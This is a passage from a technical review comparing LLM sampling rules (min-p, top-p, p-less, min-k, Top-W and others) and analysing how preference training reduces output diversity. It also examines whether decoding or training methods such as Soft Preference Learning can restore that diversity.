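|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
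| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

Min-p clearly outperforms top-p at temperatures of 1.5 and above. But greedy decoding solved 39.4% of the same GSM8K problems, more than any rule in the table, so min-p reduces the damage from a high temperature without making the high temperature worthwhile. The GPQA scores are even weaker evidence of reasoning. Random guessing would get 25%, so a score of 24.6% at temperature 3 shows that the model still gave readable answers, but not that it worked them out.

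The results for Llama models support the same conclusion, but they probably contain an error. The paper reports identical min-p accuracies for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B at temperatures 1.5, 2 and 3 (75.44%, 52.08% and 2.50%, at a threshold of 0.1), so at least one row was probably miscopied.

### The human studies

Nguyen and colleagues used human ratings to compare truncation rules on stories, where variety matters more than a correct answer. Llama 3 70B responded to the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at three temperatures, with a stricter and a looser setting for each rule. The 54 participants who passed attention checks read three short samples from each configuration and rated each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p, and supported this with a single significance test on the pooled scores.

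Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the raw data and found that the participants had also rated plain sampling. The original paper did not include those ratings, which were a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the pooled test. In the stricter setting, top-p used $p = 0.1$, which is almost greedy decoding, and its three stories scored only 1.8 to 2.4 for diversity. Including such a weak baseline can make min-p look better on average even if the two rules are equal at sensible settings.

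Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested the looser setting alone, with min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.9. They compared min-p with two other methods on two ratings at three temperatures, making 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five at the 5% level. However, with 12 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. After a Bonferroni correction, which accounts for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, only min-p's higher quality than plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant.

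Bonferroni is a strict correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, leaves two significant results when applied to the published p-values. Min-p also had the highest average in all 12 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.74 points. The data are compatible with a small advantage for min-p but don't establish one.

Both analyses have a more basic weakness, which is that every participant read the same three samples from each configuration. Adding participants would make the ratings of those samples more precise, but it wouldn't show whether another three samples would get the same ratings. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that each diversity score describes only the samples shown.

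The revised paper added the missing ratings and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which had come from a search with many false matches. It also reported a second study with new participants, full-length stories and an instruction to penalise incoherence. Participants in the first study had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage that read in part "water cascader down massive cavern". The table compares the quality ratings.

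| Rule | First study, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | Second study, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 7.96 | 7.85 | 6.83 | 7.20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 7.67 | 7.75 | 7.11 | 6.67 | 7.37 | 1.23 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 8.02 | 7.98 | 7.57 | 7.33 | 6.03 | 1.27 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | – | – | – | 7.57 | 7.50 | 5.80 |

Nguyen and colleagues point to the last column (temperature 3), where min-p at 0.1 is the only rule that still produces readable stories. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody who wants good stories would choose that temperature, since min-p itself does better at temperature 1. Both are right. Min-p is the safer rule if the temperature is fixed at 3, but if the temperature can also be chosen, min-p's best quality rating (7.57) is hardly above the best for plain sampling (7.43, in a second set of ratings) or top-p (7.37), with standard errors of about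 0.25.

A high temperature could still be worth some loss of quality if it made the stories more varied. The second study can't show whether it did, because participants saw only one story per configuration and couldn't judge how much several would differ. Its highest diversity rating also seems to be a mistake. The paper reports 7.80 for min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data.

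### Why the order of temperature and truncation matters

Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their two studies to software. The first study truncated the distribution and then applied the temperature, while the second applied the temperature first. To see what this does to min-p, recall that temperature raises every probability to the power $1/T$. If temperature comes first, a token survives a threshold $b$ when

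$$\left(\frac{P(v)}{\max_u P(u)}\right)^{1/T} \ge b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{P(v)}{\max_u P(u)} \ge b^{\,T}$$

The effective cutoff falls quickly as the temperature rises. With $b = 0.1$, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's original probability at temperature 1, a hundredth at temperature 2 and a thousandth at temperature 3. With $b = 0.05$, the cutoff at temperature 3 is only one eight-thousandth, which may be why that setting failed in the second study when 0.1 did not. If truncation is applied before temperature scaling, the cutoff stays at $b$ whatever the temperature.

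Top-p is even more sensitive to the order. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 90% and 50,000 absurd tokens share the other 10% equally. Truncating first with $p = 0.9$ leaves only the sensible token. Applying a temperature of 2 first shrinks the sensible token to 1.3%, because this temperature takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, which raises tiny probabilities far more than large ones. To reach 90%, top-p then keeps about 45,000 absurd tokens, and the model picks one of them more than 98% of the time. Min-p with $b = 0.1$ still keeps only the sensible token.

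This example shows a real advantage of min-p over top-p, but it also shows that truncating before applying temperature is a simpler remedy. In the first human study, which truncated first, top-p at temperature 3 still scored 7.11. The order can't be the whole explanation, because plain sampling truncates nothing and its score at temperature 3 still fell from 6.83 in the first study to 1.00 in the second. The second study's longer stories and stricter instructions probably contributed, and the software in the first study may have applied its own truncation by default.

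The order in which truncation and temperature are applied makes little difference at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa found that reversing the order for top-p and min-p changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The program llama.cpp truncates first by default, while vLLM, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their second study, applies temperature first. Two people who report the same settings, such as "min-p 0.05, temperature 2", may therefore be sampling from different distributions.

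### Equal tuning

A rule with more settings has more chances to score well by luck. If all settings of a rule are equally good and each measurement has the same standard error, the best of ten measurements will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, while a single measurement has no such bias.

The creative-writing results for min-p show how much the number of settings tried can matter. GPT-4 Turbo compared responses from each setting with those from plain sampling at temperature 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as top-p and about ten times as many as plain sampling. The best result in the paper, a win rate of 56.5%, came from min-p at 0.1 and temperature 1.5. An appendix lists a win rate of 52.9% for the same setting with a different random seed. Each figure has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the second result does not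 clearly differ from 50%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also complained that the original table reported the higher of two scores for min-p but the lower of two for top-p. The revised table uses the higher score for both. This raises top-p's score by only 0.4 points, so it matters much less than the unequal number of settings.

To compare the methods fairly, Schaeffer and colleagues ran plain sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, using models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They tested six thresholds for each truncation rule and ran every combination with three random seeds. For each rule, they drew $N$ settings at random and recorded the best score, repeating this 150 times for every $N$ up to 100. Min-p generally matched the other rules or fell slightly short. After min-p's developers objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues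 repeated the whole sweep with another format, and min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models.

The sweep is good evidence that min-p does not raise the best accuracy a model can reach. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off, because it did not measure diversity and many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where truncation has little effect. Nguyen and colleagues did examine the trade-off, running 20 settings each of min-p and top-p on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. They plotted the accuracy of majority votes against the variety of the correct solutions, measured with embeddings, and min-p reached combinations that top-p did not. The result covers one model, and variety in solutions to arithmetic problems may not be the kind of variety wanted in fiction.

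### How the later rules choose their candidates

Min-p looks only at the top token. Later rules take more of the distribution into account. *p-less Sampling*, whose results at high temperature came up earlier, removes the need to choose a threshold. It keeps every token whose probability is at least

$$L = \sum_v P(v)^2$$

which is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. In the kettle example, $L$ is 0.34, so only "stove" survives. The rule is stricter than it looks. If just two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 51% and 49%, then $L$ is 0.5002 and the second token is excluded. With two candidates, p-less always takes the more likely one unless they are exactly tied, and no finite temperature changes that. A story that could begin with "She" or "He" would begin the same way every time.

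Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logit lies within $n$ standard deviations of the highest logit, usually with $n = 1$. Temperature divides all the logits and their standard deviation by the same number, so it never changes which tokens are kept.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that the standard deviation depends mostly on tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens. Their rule looks for a cliff near the top of the list. It sorts the logits from highest to lowest as $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and computes

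$$w_i = \frac{z_i - z_{i+1}}{i\,(z_{\max} - z_{\min})}$$

then keeps every token above the position where $w_i$ is largest. A fallback keeps more tokens when the logits are nearly flat. Temperature cancels out of the fraction, so the candidates are the same at every temperature. Dividing by $i$ favours an early cut, because the drop after the third token must be more than three times the drop after the first to win. In the kettle example, the steepest drop comes after "hob", but it is only 1.4 times the drop after "stove", so min-k keeps "stove" alone.

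The table shows how many of the five kettle tokens each rule keeps, with temperature applied first for the rules that depend on it.

| Rule | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| p-less | 1 | 2 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Min-k | 1 | 1 |

P-less computes its threshold after temperature is applied, so its candidate tokens can change with temperature, as they do here. This differs from La Rosa's description of p-less as a rule whose candidates do not depend on temperature.

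*Top-H Decoding* (2025) limits the entropy of the distribution that remains after truncation. It looks for the set of tokens with the largest total probability that stays within this limit. Finding that set exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case, so top-H uses a fast approximation. In the kettle example, with an entropy limit of 0.7, "stove" and "counter" can both be kept because their entropy together is 0.64, but adding "hob" would raise it to 0.99.

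Top-W adds a measure of meaning. Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models*, choose the set $S$ that minimises

$$W_1(P, q_S) + \lambda H(q_S) - \beta \log \Gamma_S$$

Here $q_S$ is the rescaled distribution over the tokens kept, $H$ is its entropy and $\Gamma_S$ is the total probability of those tokens before rescaling. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest total of probability moved times distance between token embeddings that turns one distribution into the other. When a single token is removed, $W_1$ equals its probability times its average distance from the remaining tokens. If that average is 0.3 for "hob" and 1.4 for "moon", removing "hob" alone gives a $W_1$ of 0.048 and removing "moon" alone gives 0.042. These values are almost equal, although "hob" is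 more than five times as likely, because the remaining tokens are closer substitutes for "hob".

An exact solution would take too long at every token, so Top-W alternates between updating an estimate of the distances and choosing the best set for that estimate. If $\beta$ is no larger than $\lambda$, the second step can always choose a single token. Larger values of $\beta$ keep more tokens. The defaults are $\lambda = 2.2$ and $\beta = 2.8$. Generation is about 5% slower than with the simpler rules.

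### What the later rules achieve

The evidence for these rules comes from tasks with checkable answers, language-model judges and a few human comparisons. None of the results below is an average reward from a preference reward model, so they are only indirect evidence about reward. The table gives each paper's reported GSM8K accuracy at temperatures 1 and 2.

| New rule | Model | Top-p, T = 1 | Top-p, T = 2 | Min-p, T = 1 | Min-p, T = 2 | New rule, T = 1 | New rule, T = 2 |
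|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-less | Mistral-7B | 56.9 | 0.2 | 55.0 | 45.7 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| Top-H | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 | 2.7 | 48.9 | 13.7 | 76.4 | 39.4 |
| Top-W | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 | 2.7 | 48.9 | 13.7 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| Min-k | Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 46.6 | 75.4 | 62.7 | 77.4 | 76.7 |

Min-p beats top-p at temperature 2 in every row. Results from groups with no stake in min-p therefore support its developers' narrower claim that it degrades more slowly than top-p when temperature is applied before truncation. Each later rule degrades even more slowly. At temperature 1, the gains are small for p-less and min-k, and they look large for top-H and Top-W partly because the scores for competing rules are odd. Min-p's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B is 48.9% at temperature 1 but 58.0% at temperature 1.5, and Nguyen and colleagues report more than 80% for the same model at temperature 1. Gholami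 Davoodi and colleagues copied the competing rules' GSM8K scores from the top-H paper instead of rerunning the tests, so differences in software or prompts may account for part of the gap.

Stability at high temperatures is also less impressive if a rule leaves so few candidate tokens that temperature has little effect. Ding and colleagues report 74.8% for min-k at temperature 10, where top-k, top-p and min-p all score zero. But when only one candidate remains, every temperature gives the same token. Within-response diversity under p-less also barely changes with temperature, measuring 0.63 at temperature 0.5 and 0.64 at temperature 2 on science questions. A direct test would measure how much ten responses to the same prompt differ at each temperature and compare the result with greedy decoding and with top-p at a low temperature.

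Some ways of summarising results automatically favour rules with this stability. For example, *p-less Sampling* ranks rules by their average accuracy over temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Two-thirds of that range lies above 1, where p-less is strongest but few people run their models.

Results from language-model judges are similar. In creative writing with Llama-2-7B, p-less had a win rate of 65.6% against plain sampling at temperature 2, where top-p had none. At temperature 1, p-less had the lowest win rate of the seven rules, at 55.1%, compared with 62.1% for top-p. With 100 prompts, most of the differences between rules at temperature 1 are within the margin of error. For Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred min-k to greedy decoding in 58.6% of comparisons at temperature 1 and 53.6% at temperature 3. The higher temperature therefore did not improve judged quality.

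Top-W won or tied for first in 12 of 15 combinations of model and temperature on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge. It won 8 of 15 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. On three creative-writing prompts, however, Top-W scored highest in 9 of 27 cases and min-p in 8. A larger $\beta$ raised Top-W's count to 12, but min-p received no extra tuning.

The human comparisons provide only weak evidence. For p-less, three of the paper's authors and three other people compared stories at temperature 2 with stories from plain sampling, and the majority preferred p-less in 58.8% of cases. The published percentages are consistent with 40 wins in 68 untied pairs, which chance could easily produce, and the raters did not compare p-less with min-p or top-p. For min-k, four people judged 200 pairs against top-nσ. They preferred min-k in 75, top-nσ in 67 and neither in 58, which is not a significant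 difference.

Independent tests are even rarer. La Rosa's experiments included min-p and top-nσ, but not p-less, top-H, Top-W or min-k. In three models tested up to temperature 2, top-p delayed the collapse in accuracy in half of the model-task combinations, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it. Gholami Davoodi and colleagues, a separate group with a rival method, ran the released top-H code on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

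### Comparing trade-offs instead of settings

Most of these papers compare rules at the same temperature, but a given temperature has a weaker effect under a stricter rule. The invented figures below show how this can make the comparison unfair.

| Temperature | Rule A, quality | Rule A, diversity | Rule B, quality | Rule B, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70 | 0.30 | 75 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 0.50 | 65 | 0.40 |
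| 2.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.50 |

At temperature 2, rule B scores 40 points higher than rule A on quality, but rule A at temperature 1.5 matches the quality and diversity of rule B at temperature 2. In this table, neither rule offers a combination of quality and diversity that beats one from the other, so switching from A to B has the same effect as lowering the temperature. To tell whether rule B improves the trade-off, one has to sweep each rule over its settings, plot quality against diversity, and check whether B's Pareto front has higher quality than A's at the same diversity.

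*p-less Sampling* plots accuracy against diversity for science questions and reports that p-less has the highest accuracy at each level of diversity. But the plot measures diversity within each response, so it doesn't show whether separate responses differ.

The points on such a plot also need error bars, and pairing, which means testing the rules on the same problems, makes these much smaller. Suppose rule A solves 350 of 500 problems and rule B solves 365. If the rules were tested on different problems, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of 5.6 points. If they were tested on the same problems and both solved 340 of them, then A alone solved 10 and B alone solved 25. The margin is now 2.3 points, so the difference is statistically significant. The margin is smaller because the paired comparison leaves out the problems on which the rules agree.

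La Rosa's analysis is a good model for benchmarks. It compares every rule with plain sampling on the same questions, resamples whole questions so that repeated answers don't count as independent evidence, and calculates one upper bound for the largest gain among all the comparisons. Its main limitation is that it tests each truncation rule only at the single setting recommended in that rule's paper. Human studies should treat multiple ratings of the same story with similar care. A study with many stories and a few raters for each would give better evidence about a decoding rule than one with many raters and three stories.

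Another approach evaluates a truncation rule one token at a time. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz compare rules at equal risk, where risk is the tendency to admit unsuitable tokens. They then measure each rule's recall, which is the share of suitable tokens it keeps, and how much its risk varies between positions. If the first four kettle tokens are suitable and "moon" is not, top-p at 0.9 has a recall of three-quarters, min-p at 0.1 has full recall, and both have zero risk.

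Nguyen and colleagues reprint results of this kind for a Mixtral model, with five rules tuned to the same average risk. Eta sampling, whose cutoff depends on entropy, had the highest recall, at 0.505, and top-k had the lowest, at 0.364. But the variation in risk was 4.7 for eta sampling and 1.8 for top-k. Mirostat, which adjusts its cutoff to keep the text about equally surprising throughout, lay between them on both measures. Top-p was worse than mirostat on both, with a recall of 0.447 and a variation of 6.3. This way of comparing rules needs no judge, but it can't detect a story that gradually loses coherence even though each token is reasonable on its own.

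With more than two criteria, a partial ranking is the most cautious summary. It ranks one rule above another only if the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked, which is accurate but unhelpful to someone who wants a single winner. According to La Rosa, a 2025 study by Garces Arias and colleagues found that the best configuration for open-ended text varies by model, so the best rule for one model may not be the best for another.

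A single score also depends on how each criterion is scaled. QText, for example, is a harmonic mean of several rescaled criteria. For coherence $c$ and diversity $d$, both between 0 and 1, the harmonic mean is

$$\frac{2\,c\,d}{c + d}$$

The combined score stays low if either diversity or coherence is low, so it penalises a rule that produces coherent but repetitive text, or varied but incoherent text. But a log-probability has no natural lower limit, so someone has to decide what value counts as zero coherence. In an invented example, setting A has a diversity of 0.9 and an average log-probability of −2.0, while setting B has 0.6 and −1.2.

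| Log-probability that counts as zero | Coherence of A | Coherence of B | Harmonic mean, A | Harmonic mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| −2.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

A scores higher on the first scale and B on the second, although neither text has changed. If the worst system in a study sets the zero point, adding one very incoherent system could reverse the order of two others. Both settings stay on the Pareto front whichever scale one uses.

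### Who can still choose?

These comparisons matter only to people who can change the decoding rule, which includes anyone who runs an open model. Nguyen and colleagues list Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp among the programs that offer min-p. Nobody knows how many people turn it on, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this can't be inferred from how popular the programs are.

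Commercial services give less control. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default temperature of 1.0 in the reference documents for OpenAI's chat completions and Anthropic's messages interfaces, and Aboulalaâ reports that several leading models no longer accept other values. Recommended temperatures for open models vary more, from 0.15 for some Mistral models to 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 in llama.cpp. All of these temperatures are at or below 1, where La Rosa found that truncation made little difference to accuracy for most models.

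## Can decoding restore diversity that alignment training removed?

How much diversity decoding can restore depends on how training changed the model's probabilities, because a decoding rule can only redistribute the probabilities the model assigns. If preference training has pushed an acceptable answer close to zero, truncation will discard that answer, and a temperature high enough to bring it back may also produce nonsense.

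### Why preference training narrows the output

Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits these preferences gives A a reward that is higher by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ideal aligned model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of A against B become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

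If 80% of people prefer A and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million. A model equally likely to give either answer before alignment training would answer A 99.9999% of the time afterward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, which derives this result, gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$. The table shows the probability of A when the reference model assigns both answers equal probability.

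| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The paper argues that training removes even harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms. By this arithmetic, whether it does depends on $\beta$, since a near tie survives at $\beta = 0.1$ but not at 0.01.

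Errors in the reward model affect the aligned model's output in the same way as real preferences. If two answers are equally good but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 points higher, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal aligned model produces the higher-scored answer 7.4 times as often. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and found that reward models agreed less with the average rating among responses of similar quality than across all responses. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any correlation weakens when the range of quality shrinks.

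Whether favouring the majority helps or harms depends on why raters disagree. They disagree on about 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of this may be random error. If so, amplifying the majority corrects careless mistakes, as a vote would. It does harm when people truly disagree, for instance about the best way to reduce income inequality, because the model then almost never gives the minority's answer.

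### How much diversity do models lose?

Kirk and colleagues documented the loss of diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), which much of the later work cites. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured it more recently in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025). They drew ten responses to each of a set of real chatbot requests and grouped responses with equivalent meanings. Llama-3-8B's responses formed 8.13 groups on average before alignment and 2.58 after it, while its average reward rose from 1.28 to 7.62. The comparison covers all of the model's post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, and the group count includes groups in which every response is bad.

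Training can reduce diversity across all responses while slightly increasing it among the good ones. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards for citing the right paragraphs and giving the right answer. They counted two responses as distinct if they earned different combinations of these rewards, and a response as competent if it scored at least half of the maximum. In pools of 30 responses, training cut the number of distinct responses from 4.04 to 1.33, but the number that were both distinct and competent rose from 0.88 to 1.09.

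On another task from the same paper, training did remove diversity. Qwen3-4B had to find routes through a maze, collecting gold and diamonds and avoiding lava. GRPO training raised the average score for the best of three routes from 0.341 to 0.432. But the best of 30 also scored 0.432, because the routes had become nearly identical. Before training, the best of 30 scored 0.714, so training had removed better routes than the ones it kept. The task used checkable rewards rather than human preferences, though the mechanism is similar.

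*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can adapt to a particular person or source from examples in the prompt. It compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. The loss of calibration was larger than the loss of accuracy. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning reduced its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the typical probability it gave the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to 2%.

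Preference training does not always narrow the output further than supervised fine-tuning does. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, diversity across responses at temperature 1 was about the same after DPO as after supervised fine-tuning alone. Finished models may also give similar answers for reasons other than alignment. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition they found comes from pretraining data, alignment, memorisation or contamination with other models' text.

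### Temperature on tokens and on whole responses

When the answer is a single token, temperature can undo the narrowing exactly. In the 80/20 example, a temperature of 10 turns odds of a million to one back into four to one. But min-p with a base of 0.1, applied after temperature, excludes the minority answer at every temperature below about 6.

In principle, decoding can also restore diversity in longer answers. If we align the five-answer model with $\beta = 0.1$, it gives D, the best answer, 99.99% of the time. Applying a temperature of 10 to whole answers then raises the effective number of answers to 3.14, with an expected reward of 2.40, compared with 4.12 and 1.30 for the original model. Most of the variety returns, and the expected reward is still much higher than the original model's. But practical decoders apply temperature to each token, and a temperature of 10 then produces gibberish.

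*Diverse Preference Learning* therefore builds the whole-response temperature into training. The KL penalty in RLHF does two jobs at once, since it favours responses that the reference model finds likely and also rewards variety. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

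Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the new model's responses, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over those responses. With $\alpha = \beta$ this is ordinary RLHF. With a larger $\alpha$, the solution is the ideal aligned model at a whole-response temperature of $\alpha/\beta$. As with DPO, one can train directly on preference pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

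The paper argues that whole-response temperature is safer than token temperature because it never changes the order of the responses, so the best one stays the most likely. Keeping the order doesn't prevent nonsense, however, because there are so many nonsensical texts that they can be likely as a group even if each one is unlikely. The two kinds of temperature are identical for a one-token response, so in the earlier example with 50,000 absurd tokens, both would produce nonsense almost every time at temperature 2. The method's stability in practice is probably due partly to its training data, which contain only readable responses.

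### How well does Soft Preference Learning work?

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning at whole-response temperatures from 1 to 11. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 test prompts and measured diversity by the distance between embeddings. They also had GPT-4o mini read four responses at a time and rate how much they disagreed logically and how much their content differed. They measured quality by average reward, the average log-probability of the responses under the reference model, and the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard.

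Soft Preference Learning had a better Pareto front than DPO with token temperature on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. It beat every sampling rule, including top-k, top-p and min-p at raised temperatures, on six pairings and was competitive on the other three. Truncation can therefore recover part of what token temperature cannot. Two of the quality measures, reward and reference probability, are close to what the method optimises, so Arena-Hard is the most independent test.

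Embedding distance and logical disagreement rose steadily with temperature, but the third diversity measure, the content score, fell at the highest temperatures. This may be because the judge found little content in incoherent text, whereas such text still increases embedding distance.

A set of two-sentence stories about a doctor illustrates the trade-off between diversity and coherence. The DPO model kept calling the doctor Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more, but one ended in fragments of computer code. At a whole-response temperature of 2, Soft Preference Learning produced varied names and relatives with much less loss of coherence. But each whole-response temperature needs its own training run, while anyone who runs a model can change its token temperature without retraining.

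A second experiment tested whether the extra variety helps to solve problems. The researchers trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 school maths problems from GSM8K. On the hard problems, which a similar model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% at best-of-128 and beat DPO with a tuned token temperature by 4%, so tuning the temperature alone produced more than half of the gain. Soft Preference Learning needed 84 samples to match what DPO achieved with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

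### Does the failure of min-p call for new training?

Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce repetition using min-p sampling with a base of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer pairs of responses had a similarity above 0.9, but 61.2% were still above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded, as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling rule is weak evidence about other rules or about prompts, which is a sound point. They also object that Jiang and colleagues never showed a change in training that works. This is true of *Artificial Hivemind* itself, but Soft Preference Learning is an example of such a change. Finally, they doubt that min-p increases diversity, citing their reanalysis of its human studies. This doubt does not settle the question, because the experiment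 in *Artificial Hivemind* also raised the temperature to 2 and so tested more than the effect of min-p. Their objection to the 0.8 threshold applies here too, since many pairs with different ideas also exceed it.

The two sides are now closer than this exchange suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls decoding "an important part of the solution" and training "another crucial component". Its remaining argument is that decoding leaves users to choose and configure a method. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that a provider can reword users' prompts without involving them.

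The test of rewording used five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, all written before any results were seen. One asked for a creative metaphor, another told the model to write as a poet with startling imagery, and another told it to guess what most language models would say and do something else. Fifteen models answered each version 50 times on each of twelve topics. Each rewording produced more diverse responses than the original in 79.6% to 91.7% of the 108 combinations of topic, diversity measure and level of pooling. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of a single model's responses (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings spread) from 17.4 to 28.9. It also gave the shortest responses, so longer text does not explain the increase.

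The effect on ideas was less clear. When Claude Fable 5 labelled each response with one core idea, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt and to 3.97 with the instruction to avoid the usual answer, but neither change was statistically significant. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of responses that the labeller could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses may contain unusual ideas or no clear idea. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality, so the experiment shows that prompts can change the embedding scores, but not that they improve the metaphors.

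### Choosing the idea before the words

Raising the temperature of every token mostly varies the wording. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, avoid this by splitting generation into two steps. The model first writes a short intent, such as a few keywords or a summary, at a high temperature. It then writes the response at a lower temperature, with both the prompt and the intent in view. For an intent $i$ and a response $r$, the entropy of the responses is

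$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r \mid i) - H(i \mid r)$$

Raising the temperature for the intent raises the first term. Raising it for the response raises the second term but can also raise the third, because a rambling response drifts from its intent. The method therefore samples the intent at a higher temperature than the response. It can be used by prompting an existing model or by fine-tuning a model on data with intents added.

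The table shows how many of 182 competitive programming problems Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved with one, five and ten attempts. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Method | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| Min-p | 34 | 47 | 51 |
| Intent first | 30 | 50 | 55 |

Writing the intent first solved seven more problems than ordinary sampling when the model had ten attempts, but four fewer when it had one. These are small differences on one set of problems. On the MATH benchmark, stating a plan before each step probably helped the model reason, and the benefit seems to come from that rather than from added variety. Intents written as dense summaries raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5% with one attempt, but only from 71.3% to 73.5% with four, and using the same temperature for the intent and the text that followed it worked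 just as well.

In the test closest to preference training, Ahmed and colleagues used DPO on Qwen2.5-7B and measured diversity as the entropy over groups of responses with the same meaning. The model trained with intents had a higher average reward at every level of diversity, although the reward model came from the same preference data. Its responses were also less likely to be incoherent or insubstantial. But an automatic classifier scored 14 undesirable traits, and five of them, mainly kinds of toxicity, became more common. Preference training removes some responses for good reason, and a method that increases diversity can restore them.

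### Going back to the model before alignment

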